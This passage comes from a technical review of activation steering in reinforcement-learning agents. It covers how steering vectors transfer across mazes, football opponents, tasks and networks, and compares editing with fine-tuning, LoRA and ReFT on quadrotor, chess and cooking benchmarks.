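A vector with a budget of 0.1 would therefore cause a divergence of about 0.3 in a setting where the policy is three times as sensitive to it. An engineer should recalculate the strength before concluding that a vector has failed to transfer.

### The maze agent and its cheese

An early study of transfer, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined a single agent whose network had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese always lay in the top right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

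The researchers edited a layer about halfway through the network. Its activation has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze, which makes 32,768 numbers in all. Eleven of the channels tracked the location of the cheese. To make a "cheese vector", the researchers placed the agent at the start of a maze and calculated

v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese).

Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The researchers tested this in 100 mazes but computed a separate vector for each one, so the result mainly shows that the method works in many layouts. When they took a vector from one maze and subtracted it in another, the agent ignored the cheese only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This finding is qualitative, and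 the paper illustrates it with one pair of mazes that have different walls but the cheese in the same place.

A small example shows why distance would matter. Suppose one row of a channel has five entries, and cheese at the third entry gives (0, 0, 3, 0, 0). Subtracting a cheese vector of (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) leaves only zeros, as if the cheese were gone. If the cheese in another maze is at the fifth entry, the same subtraction gives (0, 0, −3, 0, 3). This leaves the cheese signal in place and also passes the later layers a negative value that may never have occurred in training.

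The two-square limit is consistent with this. The channel's 16 entries span the full maze's width of 25 squares, so each entry covers about 1.6 squares, and a shift of two squares moves the signal by little more than one entry. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than a general desire for cheese. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did not make the agent seek cheese more, which also suggests that the vector does not control how strongly the agent wants cheese.

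Mini and colleagues made a second vector by editing a maze so that a path reached its top right corner, then subtracting the activation for the original maze from the activation for the edited one. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner. A vector from one maze often worked in others, though the paper gives no success rate. The researchers hypothesise that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. A priority is not tied to a particular location, so it could apply in any maze.

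A simpler possible explanation is that the vector is tied to a particular place on the grid. Such a vector would also transfer between mazes of the same size, because their top right corners are in the same place. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, which would be surprising if the vector controlled a single adjustable priority. Someone could test the two explanations by taking a vector from a large maze and adding it in a small one, where the corner is at a different point on the grid.

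### Supplying the location separately

An edit can work in many layouts if someone chooses its location for each one. Mini and colleagues set a single entry in one cheese-tracking channel to 5.5, at the grid position matching a chosen maze square, and the agent often went towards that square. They tuned this value by hand on one maze and then used it in others.

They measured success by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Targets far from the usual route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways.

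Bush and colleagues' Sokoban vectors had the same advantage, because the researchers added them to the squares each level required. Adding a football vector to the whole activation does not let researchers set the location separately, so any dependence on particular positions on the pitch is part of the vector.

The maze researchers also tested whether the cheese signal meant the same thing in different layouts, by replacing the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. The network could therefore use a location signal from a maze with different walls.

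The difference was smaller over whole mazes. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was at a random location and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.5–0.6%. The averages may be so low because many squares have only one sensible way to go. The 0.88% change with the cheese in the same place suggests that the channels carry some information besides the cheese's location.

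### Football vectors against new opponents

The best multi-agent evidence comes from the pressing team, which rarely passed before Poupart and colleagues steered it. They recorded its matches against three opponents (the defensive passers, the flank team and the offensive passers) and fitted a separate passing vector to the matches against each one. They then tested every vector against all three opponents and a copy of the pressing team.

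All three vectors raised the average number of completed passes against all four opponents. The published averages include 22.6, 28.2, 29.8 and 40.0 passes per match, with standard deviations of 11 to 15. Without a vector, the team averaged 6.0 in self-play. The increases are large, but the ranking of the vectors is less certain. If each average comes from five matches, as in most of the paper's football tests, the gap between 28.2 and 40.0 is only about 1.4 standard errors.

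The vector fitted to the matches with the most passing was consistently the strongest. Against at least two of the opponents, it did better than the vector fitted against that opponent, so T was above 1. For this behaviour, having enough passes to learn from seems to matter more than fitting the vector against the opponent it will be used on. However, each opponent had only one vector, and the opponents differed in other ways besides the amount of passing in their matches.

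The four opponents are also a narrow sample. One is the steered team itself, and Song and colleagues trained the offensive passers against the pressing team and some of its earlier versions. All four opponents had frozen policies, so none could learn to intercept the extra passes. Teams trained elsewhere, or a team that keeps learning, would be a harder test.

Completing passes is something a team can do in much the same way against many opponents, but winning depends on the opponent's weaknesses. Poupart and colleagues also fitted a vector to improve the pressing team's goal difference against the defensive passers, then tested it in self-play:

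| Opponent | Goal difference without vector | Goal difference with vector | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive passers (used for fitting) | −1.00 ± 1.22 | 0.20 ± 0.84 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the pressing team | 0.20 ± 0.45 | −0.40 ± 0.55 | 0.126 |

The average improved against the opponent used to fit the vector and fell against the other. If there were five matches per condition, each change is slightly less than two standard errors, so this is only weak evidence of opponent-specific play. The same vector also changed the policy about a quarter more in self-play, so a fixed strength can have different effects against different opponents.

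### New teammates

Agents that train together come to rely on one another's specific behaviour, which researchers call co-adaptation. An intervention that improves an agent's performance with its usual partner may therefore worsen it with a different one.

Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and pass smoothly only if exactly one of them yields. If the edited robot yields with probability p and its partner with probability q, they pass smoothly with probability

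p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

An edit raises the agent's probability of yielding, p, from 0.5 to 0.9. Smooth passing then rises from 50% to 82% with a partner that rarely yields (q = 0.1), but falls from 50% to 18% with a partner from another team that usually yields (q = 0.9).

No published experiment appears to have fitted an activation edit with one set of teammates and tested it with another. In the main football tests, the steered players kept the teammates they had trained with. The 46 Overcooked partners that Mon-Williams and colleagues used would suit such a test, but their study did not edit the agent's memory.

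### A different task

Both the quadrotor edits and the concept corrections for tag robots still worked when real robots replaced simulated ones, which changes the physics but not the task. Transfer to a new task is harder, and no one appears to have published a test of the same activation edit in two different multi-agent tasks.

One practical obstacle to testing transfer between tasks is that the football, quadrotor and tag policies each perform a single task, with their own observations and actions. A football vector can be added to the quadrotor network's 30-number activation only if it also has 30 entries, and those entries would have no football meaning there. A useful test needs one network that performs several tasks, such as full matches and small-sided games. An engineer could then fit a vector in one task, try it in the others and compare it with vectors fitted in those tasks.

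The nearest multi-agent work, *ASALT* (2026), changes the input by training networks to convert observations from a new task into the format that an existing policy expects. If E is such a network and G(F(·)) is the existing policy, the action for observation o is a = G(F(E(o))). The simplest version converts each agent's observation separately, which may miss information about how the agents coordinate. Another version uses attention to combine the agent's own condition with information about allies and enemies, as in StarCraft battles. *ASALT* reuses a whole policy, so it does not show whether an edit to that policy's behaviour would still work in a new task.

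Language models offer some indirect evidence because one network can play many games. A vector that still changes the model's actions in a new game may not have the same effect on cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's vector increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it shifted the model towards hunting hare, which never helps the partner. An engineer who measured only the change in action probabilities would have seen an effect in both games and could have mistaken it for successful transfer.

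### Another network

Two networks can follow the same policy but store information in different entries. In the left-or-right policy from the first section, adding 2·(0, 1) to the activation (1, 0) raises the probability of right from 0.27 to 0.73. A twin network might store the score for right first, so that its activation for the same observation is (0, 1). Adding 2·(0, 1) to the twin's activation gives (0, 3), which lowers the probability of right from 0.27 to 0.05. Separately trained networks differ in more complicated ways, because training doesn't fix which entry or direction should represent what.

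Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* by joining the first half of one network to the second half of another. They used single agents that drive a simulated car around a track from images. When the halves came from networks trained in the same conditions but with different random seeds, the joined networks scored 175 on average, compared with about 830 for intact networks.

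They then fitted a conversion between the two networks. They collected matching observations, called anchors, by replaying the same actions in both environments or by recolouring the images. From the two networks' activations for these anchors, a standard matrix calculation gives R and b such that

h_B ≈ R h_A + b.

With this conversion, the joined networks scored 822. The average cosine similarity between matching activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, rose from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99.

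The same conversion could in principle carry a steering vector. Editing network A and converting the result gives

R(h_A + αv) + b = (R h_A + b) + αRv,

so the corresponding vector for network B is Rv. For two football teams whose observations have the same format, anchors would be easy to obtain, since an engineer could run the same recorded observations through both networks. No one appears to have tested whether a passing vector converted in this way still increases passing.

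In a second game, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, converted activations were again very similar to the originals, but the joined networks scored only 19. Intact networks scored 221, and joined networks without conversion scored −413. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small errors spoiled the landing. A conversion can also be accurate on average but poor along the direction of a particular steering vector. For example, anchors from a team that rarely passes may contain little information about how the networks represent passing.

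An alternative is to train networks in a shared format from the start. In a method that Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) describe in *R3L*, the second half of the network receives only the similarities between the current activation h and the activations a₁, a₂, … for a set of anchors:

zᵢ = (h·aᵢ) / (‖h‖‖aᵢ‖).

If another network's activations are a rotated copy of these, every zᵢ stays the same, because rotation does not change the angle between two vectors. Joined networks trained in this way scored 781 on the standard driving task. They did much worse at slow driving, where one combination scored 268. Even intact networks using the shared format scored only 624 there, compared with 996 for ordinary networks. The method also cannot be used on a team whose policy is already frozen, because the second half of the network must learn to use the similarities.

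*Policy Stitching* (2023) splits a robot's policy into a module for the task and a module for the robot's body. It trains a policy for each of two robot-task pairs, then joins the task module from the first to the robot module from the second without further training. Similarly, in the driving experiments, the first half of a network worked with second halves trained for different versions of the task. When one version rearranged the car's commands, for example, a converted combination scored 846. The first halves' representation of the track did not depend on the order of the commands. Edits to what an agent represents about its surroundings may therefore transfer between related tasks better than edits close to the choice of action, although these studies did not test edits to behaviour.

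### The evidence for each kind of transfer

| What changes | What researchers reused | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States within a task | Fitted vector | Poupart and colleagues: one football team, five new matches | Completed passes rose from 6.0 to 29.8 |
| Layout | Fitted vector | Mini and colleagues: one maze network, mostly qualitative | Cheese vector worked within about two squares; corner vector often worked |
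| Opponents | Fitted vector | Poupart and colleagues: three vectors, one team, four frozen opponents | Average completed passes rose in every pairing |
| Teammates | | None found | |
| Simulated to real robots | Editing system or concept layer | Das and colleagues: up to four quadrotors; Zabounidis and colleagues: 20 games per condition | Both worked, but the quadrotor papers give no success rate |
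| Multi-agent task | Whole policy with a trained input converter | *ASALT* | No test of an activation edit found |
| Game played by one language model | Fitted vector | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos: prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt | Cooperation rose in the first game and fell in the second |
| Network | Half of a policy with a fitted conversion | Ricciardi and colleagues: single agents, five seeds | Driving score rose from 175 to 822; landing remained poor |
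| Network | Steering method, with new vectors | Poupart and colleagues: four football teams, three behaviours | Most attempts had no clear effect |

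## When is an intervention better than retraining?

Intervening makes most sense when the frozen policy already has the skills that the new behaviour needs. Retraining can give a policy new inputs and new skills, but it can also damage existing skills. If each team or task needs a newly fitted intervention, an engineer could spend that effort on retraining instead. Few studies compare the two directly, and retraining was at some disadvantage in most of those comparisons.

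### How fine-tuning erodes old skills

Fine-tuning for a new aim can make a policy worse at what it did before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. All of a network's skills depend on the same weights, and ordinary training on a new task adjusts those weights without checking what happens to the old ones. If fine-tuning changes weight i by Δᵢ, the loss on the old task rises by roughly

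½ Σ fᵢΔᵢ²,

where fᵢ measures how strongly the old task depends on that weight. Suppose one weight has f = 10 and another has f = 0.1, and moving either by 1 would teach the new task equally well. Moving the more important weight raises the old task's loss by 5, and moving the other raises it by 0.05, but ordinary fine-tuning has no reason to prefer the cheaper change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives it one by adding a penalty of this form to the training loss.

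In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour makes forgetting worse. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found that a policy deteriorates in situations it does not visit early in fine-tuning, even if it handled them well before. By the time the agent reaches the later part of a game, it may have lost the skills it needs there. Standard techniques for retaining skills raised the best score for a neural network in the dungeon game NetHack from 5,000 to over 10,000 points.

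Teams of agents also forget earlier tasks when they are trained on new ones. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on one Overcooked kitchen after another, then tested them on all the kitchens. A score of 1 is the best that one cook could achieve alone. In small kitchens, two cooks averaged 0.05 after plain fine-tuning, 1.61 with a version of EWC, and 1.75 with PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each kitchen. Each figure comes from five training runs.

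With EWC, teams of four cooks forgot much more than teams of two in medium-sized kitchens. Forgetting was 0.82 for four cooks and 0.06 for two, on a scale from 0 (no loss of earlier performance) to 1 (complete loss). In small kitchens it stayed below 0.3 for every team size, so the number of agents is not the only cause.

Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in formation control. Their simulated agents learned a three-agent formation and a five-agent formation perfectly when trained on either alone. After learning both in sequence, in either order, the typical team could no longer form the first one at all.

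One method between editing and retraining freezes the first half of the policy, F, after the first task and retrains only the second half, G. Across six formations with three to seven agents, teams that combined this with existing retention methods solved about 99% of episodes just after learning each formation, and an average of 69% at the end of training. Freezing an untrained F reduced these figures to 64% and 38%, so the method depends on F having learned something useful. The method also needs a separate output layer for each formation and a label saying which formation is required.

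How far the policy moves seems to matter in retraining as well as in steering. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence caused by fine-tuning predicts how much a model forgets, and that reinforcement learning forgets less than training on fixed examples. Engineers can limit this divergence during fine-tuning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game-playing model whose training collapsed when researchers removed such a limit.

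### Was the quadrotor comparison fair?

Das and colleagues compared several ways of teaching their quadrotors to fly in formation, using the same reward and number of simulator steps for each. In one, a second policy corrected the rotor thrusts directly instead of editing activations.

| Method | Formation error | Collision-free episodes | Robots that reached their goals safely |
|---|---|---|---|
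| Original policy | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Training from scratch | 4.715 | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Thrust correction | 0.247 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Closed-loop activation editing | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

Activation editing did much better than fine-tuning on every measure, but the fine-tuned policy probably had less information. The steering policy received data on all three teammates, which is more than the original policy can observe, and the paper does not mention any new inputs for fine-tuning. A robot can't keep the right distance from a teammate it can't observe, so this may explain part of the gap.

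The thrust correction is a better-controlled comparison because it had the same inputs, reward and learning algorithm as the steering policy. Its error was almost three times the steering policy's, so extra information and training do not fully explain the success of editing. This is probably because a policy that adjusts four rotors directly has to learn to balance their thrusts, while the frozen layers handle that balancing for the steering policy. The result doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work with the extra inputs.

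Editing probably also had the advantage of more tuning. Das and colleagues chose the reward weights in preliminary experiments with the steering policy and tested three types of output distribution for it. They describe no similar search for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned policy also started well and then got worse, but the table shows its performance at the end of training, when an engineer would normally keep the best version from the whole run.

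The policy trained from scratch had the hardest task, because it had to learn to fly in only the number of steps needed to train an addition to a policy that already could. Its failure shows that building on existing skills reduces the training needed, an advantage that fine-tuning shares.

A fairer test of fine-tuning would add the teammates' positions to the original policy's inputs, limit how much fine-tuning could change the policy, and select the best version on separate flights. The published result is good evidence that editing can work well on this system, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't work well.

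### Steering vectors, LoRA and ReFT

Two methods change a network more cheaply than full fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a layer's original weights W fixed and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is a small number called the rank. A layer connecting 256 units to 128 has 32,768 weights, but a rank-4 correction needs only 4 × (256 + 128) = 1,536 numbers.

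ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, changes the activation instead of the weights. In general form, the edit is

h′ = h + U(Vh + b),

where U and V are narrow matrices and b is a short vector, all learned by training. ReFT is therefore a representation-level intervention itself. Unlike a fixed steering vector, its edit depends on the current activation.

Poupart and colleagues compared their steering vector, which they calculate from a temporary reward, with both methods and with full fine-tuning. They scaled each method to a policy-change budget of about 0.1. The grid results are averages over five fits, and the football results are averages and standard deviations over five matches.

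| Method | Grid: probability of top route | Grid: numbers stored | Football: attempted passes | Football: completed passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.43 | | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 6.0 ± 4.6 |
| ReFT | 0.77 | 66 | 26.0 ± 13.1 | 16.0 ± 13.5 |
| LoRA | 0.75 | 76 | 56.4 ± 23.8 | 32.0 ± 17.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.83 | 484 | 10.0 ± 11.9 | 4.8 ± 6.5 |
| Steering vector | 0.80 | 32 | 64.0 ± 31.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 |

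In the grid, the differences between methods are no larger than the variation between fits. When the researchers instead chose the best strength for each method, fine-tuning reached 0.86 and the vector 0.82. Fine-tuning had a clearer lead in the other direction, where it raised the probability of the bottom route from 0.57 to 0.92, while the vector raised it to 0.83. With only one demonstration of each route, the vector was about as good as fine-tuning.

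In football, LoRA and the vector increased completed passes equally well. The team completed 57% of its attempted passes with LoRA and 47% with the vector, but five matches are too few to establish a difference. Neither method improved the team's goal difference.

Fine-tuning failed here, but the researchers tested a narrower form of it than usual. They adjusted the weights using a fixed set of recorded matches, then scaled the change to fit the budget. Ordinary fine-tuning would collect new matches after every update and could move the policy much further. When Song and colleagues rewarded passing during training, their teams passed more. Full fine-tuning may have failed here because it had few passes to learn from, spread its limited change over many weights, and used most of the budget on changes unrelated to passing.

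### Combining three chess tactics

Poupart and colleagues tested whether separately fitted changes work together in Maia-1500, a chess network that imitates the moves of human players rated about 1500. The network learned from human games, not by reinforcement learning, and the test had no opponent, so the study provides better evidence about combining changes than about agents that learn together.

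The researchers chose three tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece is in front and has to move, exposing the one behind. For each tactic, they took 40 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and gave a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other.

The vector for each tactic added one number to each of 64 channels in each of the network's six main blocks, with the same number used at all 64 squares of the board. That makes 384 numbers per tactic and 1,152 for all three. The researchers gave every change a budget of 0.1 on its own and then added the three together without reducing their strength. They measured the gain on new puzzles as the average increase in

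ln π(correct move | position).

A gain of 0.40 multiplies the probability of the correct move by about 1.5, and a gain of 0.80 multiplies it by about 2.2. The table gives averages over five fits.

| Method | Numbers stored | Gain from one tactic's change | Gain with all three | KL divergence with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.378 | 0.761 | 0.661 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 | 0.658 |
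| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 | 0.670 |
| Steering vector | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 | 0.689 |

The vectors matched fine-tuning while storing 576 times fewer numbers. Fine-tuning had only three updates, but this probably did not limit its gain, which was the same after one update and after ten. Ten updates raised the vectors' combined gain to 0.852 but also changed the policy more.

Combining the vectors for forks, pins and skewers also increased the gain on each tactic by at least about 50%. Overlap between the vectors may explain this. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so three unrelated vectors would give a total of about 0.3, and three identical ones about 0.9. The measured value of 0.69 suggests considerable overlap. Each vector may push the network towards sharp tactical moves in general, in addition to any effect specific to its own tactic.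 Applying the fork vector alone to pin puzzles would test this. Combining vectors with opposing aims, such as attacking and defending, could be much harder.

Poupart and colleagues repeated the test with models of players rated 1100 and 1900, fitting new vectors for each. The combined gain was 0.897 at 1100, compared with 0.931 for fine-tuning, and 0.928 at 1900, compared with 0.911 for fine-tuning. No method was best at all three rating levels.

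The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of method. Vectors in the first block alone gave a combined gain of 0.765 with only 192 numbers, but vectors at the network's output stage made the correct moves slightly less likely. The amount of data mattered less, since five puzzles per tactic already gave a gain of 0.725.

None of this shows that the models play better chess. Every test position contained a tactic, but most positions in a real game do not, and a model that plays as if they all did could make unsound attacks.

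### What each option costs

A fixed vector needs little new data, but it relies on earlier training. *SteerAct* (2026), for example, used 24 labelled attempts per task to steer a simulated robot arm whose policy had already learned from 500 demonstrations of each task. Closed-loop editing needs its own reinforcement learning for each new behaviour. In the quadrotor comparison, this took as many simulator steps as fine-tuning, and the method also required training an autoencoder.

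Retraining can also be quick. Tomilin and colleagues' cooking agents trained for 100 million steps in about two minutes on a single high-end GPU. A physical robot that makes 100 decisions per second would need more than 11 days to take as many steps. Saving data is therefore most valuable when the simulator is slow or training has to happen on real hardware.

Interventions can save storage when one large model needs many variants. *SKILL2STEER* (2026) converts written instructions for a language-model agent into activation changes that take up 9.25 times less space than a set of added weights. This saving can disappear when the policy is small. The networks that make a quadrotor more cautious are several times larger than Huang and colleagues' policy for real quadrotors, so a second, fine-tuned copy of that policy would take less memory.

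An engineer who keeps the original weights can reverse any of these changes. Edits are especially convenient to switch off during a task, and *SKILL2STEER* does this to let its agent reason for longer. In a team, however, restoring the policy may not immediately restore the earlier behaviour, because the agent's memory may still reflect past edits and its partners may have adapted to them.

Neither intervention nor retraining usually slows an agent down much. An engineer can build a fixed vector into the network's constants, and a fine-tuned network runs as fast as the original. For a large robot model, Babu and colleagues found that their controller took very little computing time compared with the model itself. Das and colleagues' collision-avoidance edits were also fast enough to run on board small quadrotors.

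Both approaches require access to the network's internals. An operator who can only send observations and receive actions cannot edit activations or fine-tune weights, and has to change the robot's goal, inputs or final commands instead.

Das and colleagues argue that fine-tuning forces engineers to validate a policy again. Editing the policy's internal representations does too, because any team that behaves differently needs new tests. But if the edit switches on only in danger, each robot otherwise follows exactly the policy that the engineers have already tested, so they can concentrate on the situations that trigger the edit. They still have to test the whole team, since one robot's swerve changes what its neighbours encounter.

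An intervention can damage a policy's skills even though it leaves the weights unchanged. When Das and colleagues limited their steering policy to offsets, without multipliers, formation error was low, at 0.096, but only 76.4% of episodes were collision-free, compared with 93.5% after fine-tuning. In the camera task, the offsets-only version avoided collisions in only 45.8% of episodes. The edits rather than the autoencoder caused the damage, since 99.1% of formation flights were collision-free when activations passed through the autoencoder unedited.

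### When the frozen policy lacks the skill

An edit can only produce behaviour that the later layers can carry out, and a policy-change budget limits it further. At a single decision, a budget of 0.1 can raise an action's probability from 0.1% to about 10%. If a new manoeuvre needs ten such actions in a row, each with a 10% chance, the agent will complete it on average once in ten billion attempts.

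*Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) combines steering with fine-tuning. Its steering method adjusts how a robot's policy samples actions rather than editing activations. The paper finds that steering alone cannot teach the policy new behaviour, but that two minutes of fine-tuning with LoRA, followed by steering, was faster and more robust than either alone. A team could similarly fine-tune agents to add a skill, then use a removable edit to control when and how strongly they use it, though no one appears to have tested this.

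### The best case for retraining

Large pretrained models may hardly forget earlier tasks when they are retrained. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot model with 7 billion weights on a series of tasks, using reinforcement learning and LoRA, without special steps to preserve earlier skills. Average success rose from about 57% to 81%, and success on a task fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average as the model learned later ones. Success on tasks outside the training also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1%. The results held with different task orders, robot models and simulators, with three training runs for each.

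LoRA, reinforcement learning and a very large network were all necessary. Forgetting rose to 40.9 points without LoRA, and to 78.7 when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of examples. Average success fell from about 67% to 13% when they used a smaller network, with 12 million weights. In a very large network, a change that helps a new task is less likely to disturb the weights that matter for old ones. LoRA alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that language models fine-tuned with LoRA sometimes forget roughly as much as fully fine-tuned ones.

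This evidence comes from single robots, and the football and quadrotor policies are far smaller than even the 12-million-weight network that forgot. Designers of small policies for teams therefore can't count on the same protection against forgetting. They can use the retention methods that worked for Tomilin and colleagues' cooking agents, at least while the team is small.

Retraining also lets the agents adjust to one another, which is an advantage specific to teams. If a new formation needs one robot to lead and the others to follow, joint training can develop both roles at once. A fixed vector is fitted to recordings of the old team, which contain no examples of how teammates would respond to the new behaviour.

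Changing partners are harder to handle. Tomilin and colleagues also trained one cook with eight partners in turn, each with a frozen policy. With plain fine-tuning, the cook forgot much of how to work with earlier partners, and in one kitchen it ended up delivering almost no soup. EWC preserved much more of this ability. Separate output layers for each partner helped further, but only when combined with EWC or a similar method, and they require the agent to know which partner it is working with. No published study has tested activation edits on this problem.

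### Choosing by situation

| Situation | What to try first | Evidence | When to choose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary preference, such as more passing | A fixed steering vector, with LoRA as an alternative | Poupart and colleagues: both increased one football team's completed passes about fivefold | If it fails on new matches, as it did for most other teams and behaviours, or if the change has to be permanent |
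| Rare failure that activations predict | An edit that switches on only when a classifier detects danger | Das and colleagues: about 90% fewer collisions in flights chosen because the original policy crashed | If false alarms do harm, or if the policy cannot perform the safer action |
| New skill | Fine-tuning with a limit on policy change and a method for retaining old skills | Hu and colleagues: almost no forgetting in a large single-robot model; Marzi and colleagues: complete forgetting in small teams without protection | If the policy already has the component skills and needs only new information to direct them, as in the quadrotors' camera task, try closed-loop editing |
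| Changing partners | Training with varied partners, plus EWC or a similar method | Tomilin and colleagues: one cook and eight frozen partners | If the agent can recognise each partner and one policy can't suit them all, store a separate output layer or edit for each |
| Safety guarantee | A conventional safety filter on the final commands | Neither editing nor fine-tuning provides a guarantee; a filter can, if it has accurate information about positions and obstacles | If the filter is too slow or its information is unreliable, restrict where and how fast the robots operate |
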